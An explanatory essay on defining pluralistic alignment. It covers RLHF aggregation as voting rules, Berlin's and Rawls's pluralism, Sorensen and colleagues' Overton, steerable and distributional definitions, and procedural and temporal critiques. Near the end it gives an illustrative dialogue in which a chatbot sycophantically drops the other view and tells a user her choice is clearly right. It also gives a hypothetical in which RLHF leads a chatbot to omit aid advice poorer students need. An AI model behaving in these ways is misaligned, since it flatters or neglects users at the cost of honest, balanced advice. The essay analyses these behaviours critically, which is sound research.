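# Defining pluralistic alignment: what it means to align AI with people whose values differ

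## Why pluralistic alignment needs a definition

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people who hold different and conflicting values, instead of one averaged set. It is part of the wider field of AI alignment, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes as the problem of ensuring that AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. That description leaves open whose intentions and whose norms. The omission matters a good deal for a chatbot that people consult about marriage, religion and the care of their parents, though hardly at all for a system that sorts parcels. Researchers who agree that such a chatbot should be pluralistic mean quite different things by the word.

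### How training merges many raters into one score

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with unrelated text about internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, answers in two plain sentences and stops. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of it that uses people's preferences.

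Lambert describes RLHF in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect human preferences, usually by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Third, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

That single number does not show disagreement between raters. In an invented example, a user asks whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home, and a hundred raters score three candidate answers out of ten. Sixty of the raters think adult children should not give up their own lives to care for a parent, while the other forty think children owe their parents care at home.

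| Answer | Score from each of the 60 | Score from each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the care home | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Sets out both choices | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Urges care at home | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

The care-home answer wins by a fifth of a point, although forty people out of a hundred gave it a 2 and nobody scored the answer that sets out both choices below 6. Training can magnify this gap. Halpern and colleagues point out that under strong optimisation, even a small difference in reward shifts a large share of the model's output.

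Real RLHF mostly uses comparisons, not scores, so the arithmetic differs a little. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ, rewards fitted this way rank answers by an old voting rule, the Borda count: how often, on average, raters prefer an answer to the alternatives. The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two orderings have to match. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any number at all, which no real one is.)

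In the care-home case the Borda counts are 0.6 for the care-home answer, 0.5 for the two-sided answer and 0.4 for care at home, so the winner stays the same. But if the forty dissenters came to prefer the two-sided answer to the one urging care at home, the two-sided answer's count would rise to 0.7 and it would win, even though sixty raters would still prefer the care-home answer to it. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they repeat the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. They also note that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. This data cleaning changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests an answer wins, and the care-home answer wins again without anyone having decided how far sixty people may overrule forty.

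None of this does much harm where raters largely agree, and RLHF has worked well there. But RLHF can also miss how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose advice they depend on, and the comparisons don't record this difference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a pairwise choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, the reasons for it, or whether the rater was judging for themselves or for the public. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean failing to consider a minority's preferences where ethics requires it, and doubts that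 any single RLHF pipeline could suit every quality developers want in a model.

### Value pluralism and reasonable disagreement

One response is to treat all this as an engineering fault and look for a better voting rule. Whether that would help depends on what the raters disagree about. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin began *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) by remarking that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and those are technical.

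According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin held that there are many genuine values and that they conflict, as liberty does with equality or mercy with justice, even when no one has misunderstood them. This view is called value pluralism. The opposing view, monism, is that everything worthwhile comes down to one value. For example, a utilitarian monist has to say that friendship and knowledge are valuable only so far as they contribute to happiness, according to the encyclopedia's *Value Pluralism*. Monism is simpler, and pluralists need to explain how their several values relate to one another.

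Berlin also thought that some values are incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers have used the word for a "jumble of loosely related ideas"; here it means that the values can't be measured on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone choosing between a legal and a musical career may find neither better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it often seems not to be. So neither career is better, and they aren't equal either.

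A reward model puts different values on a common scale. If Berlin was right, the care-home answer's score of 6.2 can't be an estimate of its true worth, because no such quantity exists. The score reflects how much weight training gave to duty to a parent relative to a life of one's own, and nobody chose that weighting. A monist can reply that the scale is real and the raters misjudged where the answer falls on it. The usual justification of RLHF is close to this view, since Halpern and colleagues observe that it treats conflicting judgments as noisy observations of a shared truth.

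John Rawls, the American political philosopher, claimed that people who reason carefully, in good conditions and without prejudice or self-interest, will still disagree about religion, morality and how to live. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* he called this "the fact of reasonable pluralism" and considered it a basic feature of democracy. Rawls's claim about people neither implies Berlin's claim about values nor follows from it. A utilitarian who is certain that only happiness matters can still accept that sensible people will remain unconvinced, and a castaway with nobody to argue with can still feel torn between incommensurable values. The difference matters in practice for AI, because someone who starts from Berlin will want a model to show a single user what a choice sacrifices, while someone who starts from Rawls will ask how the model should treat each of the many people it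 affects.

Rawls's idea entered alignment largely through Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divides alignment into a technical part (how to build values into a system) and a normative part (which values to build in). For the normative part, Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people can each accept for their own reasons while they go on disagreeing, rather than try to discover the true morality. Rawls called agreement of this kind an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's first reason is that every current moral theory has badly counterintuitive results in some cases or leaves too much undecided, so none is likely to be the whole truth. The second is that even if one were, its supporters still could not persuade everyone by evidence and reasoning, so building AI on it would mean imposing it on people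 who reject it. Gabriel thinks that doing so with a powerful technology could end in domination.

Gabriel's candidates show how hard this is. One is human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights that nearly everyone accepts are mostly rights against harm, which rule out some actions and give little guidance on the rest. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance but have less support. Another candidate is the principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. They would need a clear picture of the technology to choose these principles, which is difficult because there are many kinds of AI.

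A more fundamental objection is to the standard itself, "acceptable to all reasonable people". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places it somewhere between actual consent and truth, and cites philosophers who doubt that any stable position exists there. The standard also depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. Gabriel raises that question too, asking whether a system that learns values from human behaviour should exclude fundamentalists, and does not claim that data could settle it.

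### The workshops and the missing definition

By 2024 enough researchers were working on pluralistic alignment to hold their own workshop. The *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* met on 14 December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The philosopher Seth Lazar gave a keynote titled "Philosophical Foundations for Pluralistic Alignment" (Stone 2025, *NeurIPS Keynote*). Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) had already proposed three formal definitions in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism), but the workshop papers did not settle on them. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, added "temporal pluralism", in which a system that makes many decisions reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*,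 argued that there is no single correct way to implement value pluralism.

The question was still open when ICML, another large machine-learning conference, hosted the *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* in Seoul on 11 July 2026. The call for papers on the workshop's site (*Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, 2026) lists two philosophy topics, "Definitions and frameworks for Pluralistic Alignment" and "Ethical considerations in aligning AI with diverse human values". It also invites work on training methods, evaluation metrics and datasets, so researchers have been building measures of pluralism while its definition is still under discussion. Other meetings have since taken up the theme, including the PANDORA Workshop at EMNLP, a language-processing conference in Budapest. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) describes disagreement among people as often a meaningful signal of culture, social position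 and experience.

Gabriel's survey of AI ethics codes suggests what can go wrong when people adopt a shared word before agreeing on what it means. Jobin and colleagues had compared 84 such documents and found that they converged on five principles, including fairness, but differed widely on what the principles meant and whom they covered. People could easily agree on the word "pluralistic" while disagreeing in the same ways.

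### How alignment papers treat values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that alignment research in general has been vague about its central term. The researchers chose four highly cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and sorted these by citation count. They discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two of the five coders read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

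Of the papers reviewed, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, yet 90 per cent treated values as measurable and 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them. About 91 per cent did not name a particular group whose values the AI should follow. An exception was Ouyang and colleagues' paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, in which they admitted that the procedure aligned the model with a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

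These figures are rough. Smart and colleagues report agreement between coders of about 85 per cent overall, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70. On whether a paper defines value, the question behind the 79 per cent figure, coders agreed three times in four, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. The results on measurability and preferences are more reliable, with raw agreement of 89 and 86 per cent. The sample is also skewed. Three of the four seed papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so it is unsurprising that the papers citing them treat values as preferences. The collection also stops in 2024, so it includes little of the work on pluralistic alignment, which Smart and colleagues nonetheless criticise as still rooted in orthodox economics.

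Still, the broad finding is believable, and one of the weak results is interesting because it is weak. Even coders who were looking for a paper's theory of value agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether it was monist or pluralist.

### What counts for or against a definition

A definition of pluralistic alignment has to be coherent, meaning that a system could meet all its conditions at once. Suppose a definition required a model to give the majority's preferred answer and never to give an answer that a large minority rejects. In the care-home case, with the two-sided answer removed, no model could meet both requirements. Formal analysis can show, without any data, whether a definition is coherent.

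A definition also has to capture what pluralism is for. This is a philosophical question, and Berlin, Rawls and Gabriel give different reasons for wanting pluralism. A method can take account of diversity at every step and still fail to serve pluralism's purpose. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that alignment which attends to people's differences stops being plural if it ends up reducing several acceptable answers to one target.

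Pluralistic alignment also has to be measurable, which requires a reference population, meaning the people whose judgments decide whether a model counts as pluralistic, and a trustworthy record of what those people value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that such records exist for many of the most important questions, because people often answer without holding an opinion or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In tests on two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. An unchanged model could therefore match the population before those raters were removed and fail to match it afterwards.

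## Three formal definitions: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues wanted researchers who call a model pluralistic to mean something checkable, so they defined three properties that a model can have or lack. They did not set out to decide which values an AI system should have. In each definition, a model M receives a query x and gives a response y.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates how the properties differ with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50 per cent of residents want to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access.

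### The definitions in symbols and in words

Overton pluralism starts from the set of all reasonable answers to a query, which Sorensen and colleagues call the Overton window. Political scientists use the phrase for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time, and the definition extends it to any question:

W(x) = {y ∈ Y : (x, y) ∈ R}

Here Y is the set of possible answers, and R contains every pair (x, y) in which y is a reasonable answer to x. A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that its response contains every answer in the window and no unreasonable ones. On the question of car-free streets, a model passes if one response sets out all three positions, and fails if it argues for only one, however well.

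The main intended use is advice. Chatbots often give confident but inconsistent advice, and it affects what users think. A response that presents several views gives people more reason to deliberate. But such responses have to be long, and somebody has to decide which views belong in the window. That will be hard to do at scale if it takes a panel of experts for each question.

Steerable pluralism applies to a model that receives an instruction along with the query x. Let A be a set of attributes, such as values, cultures or schools of thought. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for every a in A, the response M(x, a) "faithfully reflects" a, meaning it is consistent with a or follows from it. If the model is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should discuss car-free streets with that priority throughout. Sorensen and colleagues intend this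 for personalised writing help, mental-health support and simulated debates. They reason that a model trained so heavily towards one outlook that it can't adopt another is not much use to people who don't share that outlook.

A position can be consistent with a value without following from it. Putting limited mobility first is consistent with exemptions for disabled drivers, with keeping current access, and arguably even with broad expansion if the city turns the space into wider pavements, but none of these follows from it. "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" accepts part of this point, since it expects an ethical theory sometimes to fix one faithful answer and a population to leave several open. It also acknowledges that someone has to choose which attributes to allow, and that broad ones invite stereotypes.

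The definition doesn't cover what a model should tell a user who hasn't named any attribute, and most people asking about car-free streets probably wouldn't name one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, offers one solution. Claude gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but a business building on Claude can turn this off, for instance to offer one-sided arguments for debate practice. This is roughly an Overton-pluralist default with steerable exceptions.

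Distributional pluralism compares the model with a group of people G, the reference population. The model has to be as likely to give each answer as that population is:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every answer y

If someone asked the model the car-free question 100 times, about 50 responses should favour broad expansion, 30 exemptions and 20 current access. Distributional pluralism is mostly useful for studying people, such as when a researcher tests a survey on a model before paying for human respondents. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that post-training makes models less pluralistic in this sense. They also list several limits. A model will often express a common opinion even when it is harmful, unless developers restrict the model to reasonable answers. For many open-ended questions, there may be no data on how often people give each answer. It is also unclear who G should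 be for a general chatbot, and a company running a customer-support line will not want replies that vary by chance.

### Matching the shares without covering the views

Sorensen and colleagues say that Overton pluralism "may be at odds with" distributional pluralism, and the two do conflict in the car-free streets example. A model that samples its answers at 50, 30 and 20 per cent exactly matches the city's distribution of views, but a user who asks it once learns about only one position, which for half of users would be the case for broad expansion.

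A model that always sets out all three positions covers the window, but no resident answered that way. A common measure of the mismatch is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If the three-view response counts as a separate answer, the model's distance from the residents is 1. If a researcher instead recorded only the model's closing recommendation, and that were always broad expansion, the distance would be 0.5.

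Wherever people disagree and each gives one answer, no model can satisfy both the Overton and distributional definitions on the same prompt. The definitions suit different prompts, which makes this conflict less important. A resident who wants advice can get the long response, and a planner testing a survey can get short sampled ones. But the claim that a model is pluralistic is incomplete until someone specifies the definition and the use.

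### What makes an answer reasonable

Overton pluralism depends on which answers count as "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, such as safety rules.

An answer's popularity doesn't always match the evidence for it. A new hypothesis about the cause of a rare disease might have suggestive evidence but only a few dozen supporters, while millions of people deny human evolution despite overwhelming evidence for it. Because the definition requires only evidence "or" support, both views belong in the window. Changing "or" to "and" would remove evolution denial, but also the medical hypothesis and perhaps most moral views. It is hard to say, for example, what evidence would show that adult children owe their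 parents care at home. Whether an answer to a question like that belongs in the window depends almost entirely on how many people agree with it.

The headcount has no fixed threshold. One suggestion in the Roadmap is to poll people and set a minimum level of support. If the minimum were 25 per cent, the case for keeping current access, which a fifth of the city supports, would fall outside the window in the car-free example, and a model could count as fully Overton-pluralistic without mentioning it. Unlike Rawls's reasonable pluralism, the headcount also doesn't depend on how people reached their opinions.

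Read literally, the definition of a reasonable answer can also exclude a correct one. Sorensen and colleagues define a correct answer separately, as one that people can conclusively verify or that an overwhelming majority from varied backgrounds would accept. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door provably doubles the contestant's chance of winning, but most people who first hear the puzzle say it makes no difference. "No difference" therefore counts as a reasonable answer because large numbers of people agree with it, while "switch" does not, because the evidence for it is conclusive and few people agree with it.

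The Roadmap introduces the Overton window for questions that have no single established answer, so presumably a correct answer takes precedence where there is one. But then someone has to decide whether a question is settled before applying the window, and part of the public disputes whether questions about vaccines or climate change are settled.

### False balance and the proposed remedy

False balance means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window could lead models to do this, and cite research by Megan Imundo and David Rapp on its effects on people. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) describes their three experiments, in which participants saw two positions on climate change presented as equally valid, although scientists agreed on only one.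 Participants tended to give lower estimates of the scientific consensus and seemed less likely to think climate change was worth worrying about.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists both false balance and one-sidedness among the reasons people gave for disliking AI answers on political topics. But in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) found that three small open models did not shift to false balance when users voiced doubt about settled science, though one of them rebutted vaccine myths less firmly.

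To remedy false balance, the Roadmap proposes that a model state the "support or certainty" for each answer it presents. Imundo and Rapp's results are encouraging, since stressing the expert consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate deniers. However, support and certainty correspond to the two parts of the definition of "reasonable", and the experiments tested only agreement among experts. A model could also state support by telling readers that a third of the public doubts global warming, which could easily make the false balance worse.

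Experts have no consensus on the care-home question. The only thing to report is that sixty people in a hundred lean towards the home, and a worried daughter might take that as a verdict. In practice, language models were also poor at expressing how certain they were, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024.

The remedy also lets a model cover the views and report their shares in one response, as when it sets out the three positions on car-free streets and adds "50, 30 and 20 per cent". The model is still not distributionally pluralistic, because it doesn't give each answer as often as the residents do. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the percentages a model states and the frequencies in its sampled answers are separate measurements, and that researchers shouldn't substitute one for the other. For someone who wants advice, the stated percentages are probably more useful.

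### Three kinds of benchmark

Sorensen and colleagues also define three kinds of pluralistic benchmark, because a single test score can hide a trade-off, as a reward model can. A multi-objective benchmark reports each objective separately, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model ranks at the top if no rival does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a single model can adjust, at the time of use, to different weightings of the objectives. A jury-pluralistic benchmark models each rater separately and then combines their scores with a welfare function. Its designers have to choose this function openly, and their choice can decide the result. With the care-home scores from the previous section, averaging favours the answer that recommends the home. Judging each answer by its least satisfied rater favours the one that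 sets out both choices, because its lowest score is 6 and the others' are 2 and 3. The trade-off and jury benchmarks both assume that values fit on a common scale, which believers in incommensurable values reject.

### Whose judgments define success

In their October 2026 survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani keep the three definitions and also ask whose judgments define success. They distinguish three kinds of reference population: an aggregate population with no further division, a country or region where geography is part of the comparison, and a subgroup with a shared social or demographic trait. They leave out individual users because predicting what one person wants doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many people.

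This is partly a reminder for distributional pluralism, since the Roadmap's definition already includes a population G. It adds more to Overton pluralism, whose definition refers to "significant swaths of the population" without specifying which population. Even when a researcher has specified G, the choice can hide a lot, as an example in the survey shows. In the example, two groups of equal size answer a question with two options, A and B, and a model predicts each group's answers.

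| | People choosing A | Model choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% |

The model reverses each group's views, and the errors cancel. Its total variation distance from the combined population is 0, so it is perfectly distributionally pluralistic, but its distance from each group is 0.6. If the groups were cyclists and drivers, a planner who asked the model what cyclists think would mostly get drivers' views. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and don't claim to have found such a model. A model that split its answers evenly regardless of group would be closer to each group, with a distance of 0.3.

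Smaller groups are only a partial solution. A survey that divides its respondents by age, gender and religion at once may have only a handful of people in each group, and the share who chose each answer is then too noisy to serve as a target.

The survey also sets stricter standards of evidence for each definition. For Overton pluralism, it separates two requirements that the equation M(x) = W(x) combines: coverage, the fraction of people's views that the response includes, and validity, the fraction of the response's views that people actually hold or find defensible. Suppose residents hold three views, and a model lists two of them, broad expansion and exemptions, along with a total ban on private cars, which no resident wants. Its coverage and validity are both two thirds. If only coverage were measured, a model could score well by listing every position it can generate.

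For steering towards a group, Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether the instruction brings the model closer to that group's real answers, because a model can change its answer in response to a label and still be wrong about the people. This check is too weak alone. Suppose cyclists split 80 to 20 on a question, and the model splits 50 to 50 by default. If the model always picks the majority view when asked to answer as a cyclist, its distance from the cyclists' real answers falls from 0.3 to 0.2, even though it now never gives the answer that a fifth of them hold. The survey recommends looking separately for credible answers whose probability has dropped to zero. It makes this point about distributional pluralism, but steering needs the same safeguard.

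This version defines the window as the views that people support or regard as defensible, and drops the Roadmap's separate test of evidence. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeat the original definition, but they also drop the test when they build OvertonBench's window from clusters of participants' opinions. That is reasonable for their questions, which they chose to be about values more than facts. On a factual question, however, a model would lose coverage for leaving out a popular falsehood.

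Wu and Bodhwani used their two questions to map the literature. Of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, 29 had both a clear objective and a real group of people to measure it against. Some of these works appear in more than one place, so the map has 38 entries.

| | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
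| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

The imbalance may be partly due to convenience, since opinion surveys already record how countries and demographic groups answer, while anyone studying Overton pluralism first has to collect a set of views. The counts cover only the papers this search found, and only one person classified them, so it is unknown whether another reader would agree.

Wu and Bodhwani made only four Overton assignments, so one borderline case noticeably affects the count. The subtitle of *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) calls it a framework for distributional pluralism, but they filed it under Overton, a decision they mark as borderline, because it measures coverage and not frequencies. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, stretches the Overton label in a different way. It counts a response as Overton-pluralistic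 if the response discusses values on both sides before committing to one recommendation, and models averaged 0.86 out of 1 on coverage of those values. The Roadmap contrasts Overton pluralism with picking one answer from the window, so a model that recommended the same treatment every time could score well in the clinical study and arguably fail the original definition.

The two zeros in the Overton row mean that no paper in the collection tested whether a model covers the views that a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark for this, which would ask several well-sampled groups the same contested question and record which views each group holds and which it finds defensible. On car-free streets, that could show whether people who cannot walk far merely disagree with broad expansion or think no reasonable person could support it.

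## Philosophical objections and rival definitions

To apply the three definitions, someone must first decide which answers are reasonable, which attributes a user may ask for, and which population counts. Sorensen and colleagues deliberately left these decisions open. Critics think the definitions leave out something essential to pluralism, but disagree about what.

### Who decides

In the short talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) separates two levels of choice. First-order choices settle which values a model should follow. Kasirzadeh lists four, which are what counts as a value, whose values to use, how to measure them, and how to combine them when they conflict. Second-order choices settle who may legitimately make the first-order ones, and by what process. Three options for each of the four first-order choices would give 81 ways to build a model that could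 be called pluralistic. Kasirzadeh reviewed existing projects and found that developers seemed to pick among the options somewhat at random, relying on unstated assumptions about legitimacy.

The objection assumes that making a model pluralistic involves contested choices, and that contested choices need someone with the authority to make them. Suppose a contractor builds a chatbot to advise residents on car-free streets and sets the 25 per cent threshold that leaves out the case for keeping current access. Nobody asked the residents who hold that view about the threshold. Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to pluralism hides a monist approach. The proposed remedy is a "value card" based on the parts of the framework. For this chatbot, a card might record the threshold, who set it and who can change it.

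Kasirzadeh also claims that no implementation of value pluralism is the single correct one, and that trying to converge on one contradicts pluralism itself. The second claim seems too strong, because someone can believe that there are many basic values and still think one definition of pluralistic AI is better than the others. The first claim is more plausible, and Sorensen and colleagues accept a version of it, since they think each of their definitions suits a different domain.

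A value card would tell the residents about the threshold but give them no power over it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) therefore distinguishes outcome pluralism, which is diversity in what a system produces, from procedural pluralism, which requires that affected people have "procedural standing". They must be able to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about the system, including the categories it uses. *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility* (Engelmann and Movva, 2025) had drawn a similar line between procedural and "behavioral" pluralism. Mushkani also separates degrees of power that organisers of public consultations tend to blur. Consultation lets people speak, a veto lets them stop a release, and a right of appeal obliges a named person to answer them.

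One of Mushkani's cases is a two-year project with 30 community organisations to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The final dataset held 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Training then used majority votes to turn judgments on several criteria into a single preference for each pair. Evaluators favoured the resulting model more often than the original, though neutral verdicts remained common. The participants clearly shaped the criteria, but their authority over the model's later use and revision is only partly known. Mushkani took the case from an earlier project of the same group and offers it as an illustration, not as proof that procedural pluralism produces better systems.

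In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) draw on sociology to help with such decisions. They use George Herbert Mead's work to tie the views in an Overton response to social roles, such as clinician and patient advocate. They use Jürgen Habermas's to recast steering as deliberation, and Pierre Bourdieu's to ask how power shapes the distribution of opinion that a model copies. They have not yet tested the proposal.

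Asking who decides seems to start a regress. If a residents' assembly should set the threshold, someone has to choose the assembly and decide whether commuters from outside the city belong in it, and that decision needs authority too. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes this argument against a similar idea, that people could settle value conflicts by consulting their preferences about how to settle them. Such a chain either stops at an arbitrary point or never ends.

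The regress is fatal only if a legitimate decision must rest on an earlier legitimate decision. Hardly any real institution meets this requirement, since the first voters in any democracy got the vote from people nobody had elected. Mushkani instead proposes "provisional consensus", in which legitimacy comes from public reasons, a record of dissent and a way to revise the decision. On this view, an assembly that wrongly left out the commuters can still be legitimate if they can challenge their exclusion and win. Gabriel adds that democratic processes can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, which is more than showing that it is justified.

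This reply works fairly well for a city, which has courts and elections, but less well for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries, because the company that made the first decision usually also hears the appeals. Mushkani would also exclude some views from the start, such as those that deny other people equal standing, and would let people appeal the exclusion. Whoever hears those appeals also needs authority, so the regress remains, though it is manageable.

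Procedural pluralism also can't replace the three definitions. An assembly could vote after a fair debate for a chatbot that argues only for broad expansion, and a company could build one that covers all three positions without consulting anybody. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives a more general reason to keep procedural pluralism separate from the definitions. Misalignment can come from badly specified objectives, from information that people lack about a system, or from conflict among the people it serves, and agreeing on a procedure directly addresses only the conflict.

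### Serving different people at different times

The three definitions apply to a model's answers to a given prompt. The temporal pluralism of Klassen and colleagues applies instead to a series of decisions made for the same people. They start from the premise that when preferences conflict, any single decision will suit only some of the people affected. A system that makes many decisions can compensate the others in later ones.

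Their formal version has three functions. One measures how well things have gone so far for each person, a second combines these measurements into a score, and a third determines when to measure. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how many times each friend has visited a preferred type of restaurant so far. The score is the product of all these counts, which favors even treatment because one very low count greatly reduces the product.

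Suppose each friend likes a different cuisine and the assistant books twenty dinners.

| Schedule | Counts after 10 dinners | Counts after 20 dinners | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friends take turns | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 |
| Two friends get most of the early choices | 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12 × 1,024 = 12,288 |

If the assistant measured only at the end, both schedules would score 1,024. If it measured after every dinner, both would score zero, because four friends have a count of zero after the first night. When to measure therefore matters as much as the formula, and Klassen and colleagues leave open which scheme is best.

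They note that temporal pluralism is close to distributional pluralism, since a model that gives each answer as often as the population does will, on average, satisfy each group its fair share of the time. But a group can still go unsatisfied for a long stretch. If the assistant picked each night's cuisine at random, with equal chances, there would be a 48 per cent chance that at least one friend got no preferred dinner in the first ten. Taking turns prevents this, but the assistant then has to remember its earlier choices.

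Temporal pluralism suits shared, repeated decisions, but most chatbot conversations don't involve decisions of that kind. For example, a daughter who gets one-sided advice about a care home gains nothing if a stranger hears the other side next week. Klassen and colleagues also warn that people with less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to make its users more alike. This risk affects any definition based on what people currently want.

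### Keeping disagreement visible

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) focus on individual conversations. Their first premise is that a user never sees a model's whole range of answers, only its answers to what that user has said. Their second is that RLHF teaches models to agree with whoever is talking, a tendency called sycophancy. A model could therefore express many views across its users while repeating each user's own view back to them.

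They propose that a pluralistic model has to do three things in conversation. It marks the limits of any view it expresses (scoping), it points out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence (signalling), and if it changes its position, it does so for a reason and not because the user insisted (repair). Their Pluralistic Repair Score looks at the turns where a user pushes without offering anything new:

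score = average of S × G × R over those turns

S is 1 if the model's answer scopes and 0 if not, and G is 1 if it signals and 0 if not. R is 1 if the model holds its position with adequate justification or revises it for a good reason, 0.5 for a mixed case, and 0 if it gives in. Because the terms are multiplied, a zero on any of them makes the score for that turn zero.

Suppose a daughter tells a chatbot that children shouldn't give up their own lives for a parent, and asks whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. The chatbot says that many people share her view and would choose the home, while others believe children owe it to their parents to care for them within the family. She replies, "I've thought about this enough. Just tell me the home is right." The chatbot answers, "You're right, the home is clearly the best choice."

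If those are the two views people hold, the chatbot's first answer has full coverage, and so do its two answers taken together. But the second answer gets 0 for S, G and R, so the repair score is 0. The score would have been 1 if the chatbot had said that the decision was hers to make and a common one, but that it couldn't call the home right for everyone because other families would feel they had failed in a duty.

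The dialogue also shows a weakness in the score. A chatbot that simply offered to help the daughter compare homes would also get 0, though many people would consider that the most respectful answer, since she has already heard the other side. The score also excludes the most ordinary kind of principled revision, because it covers only turns in which the user offers no new evidence or argument. If she had said that her father had fallen twice that week and the chatbot had changed its advice, the exchange wouldn't count.

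A defender of Overton pluralism can reply that the definition doesn't limit a query to the first message. If the query x is the whole conversation so far, the chatbot's second answer fails the definition because it leaves out part of the Overton window. On this reading, the criticism applies to researchers who test one prompt at a time. But to meet the definition literally, a model would have to recite every reasonable view at every turn, while repair requires only that it not hide the disagreement.

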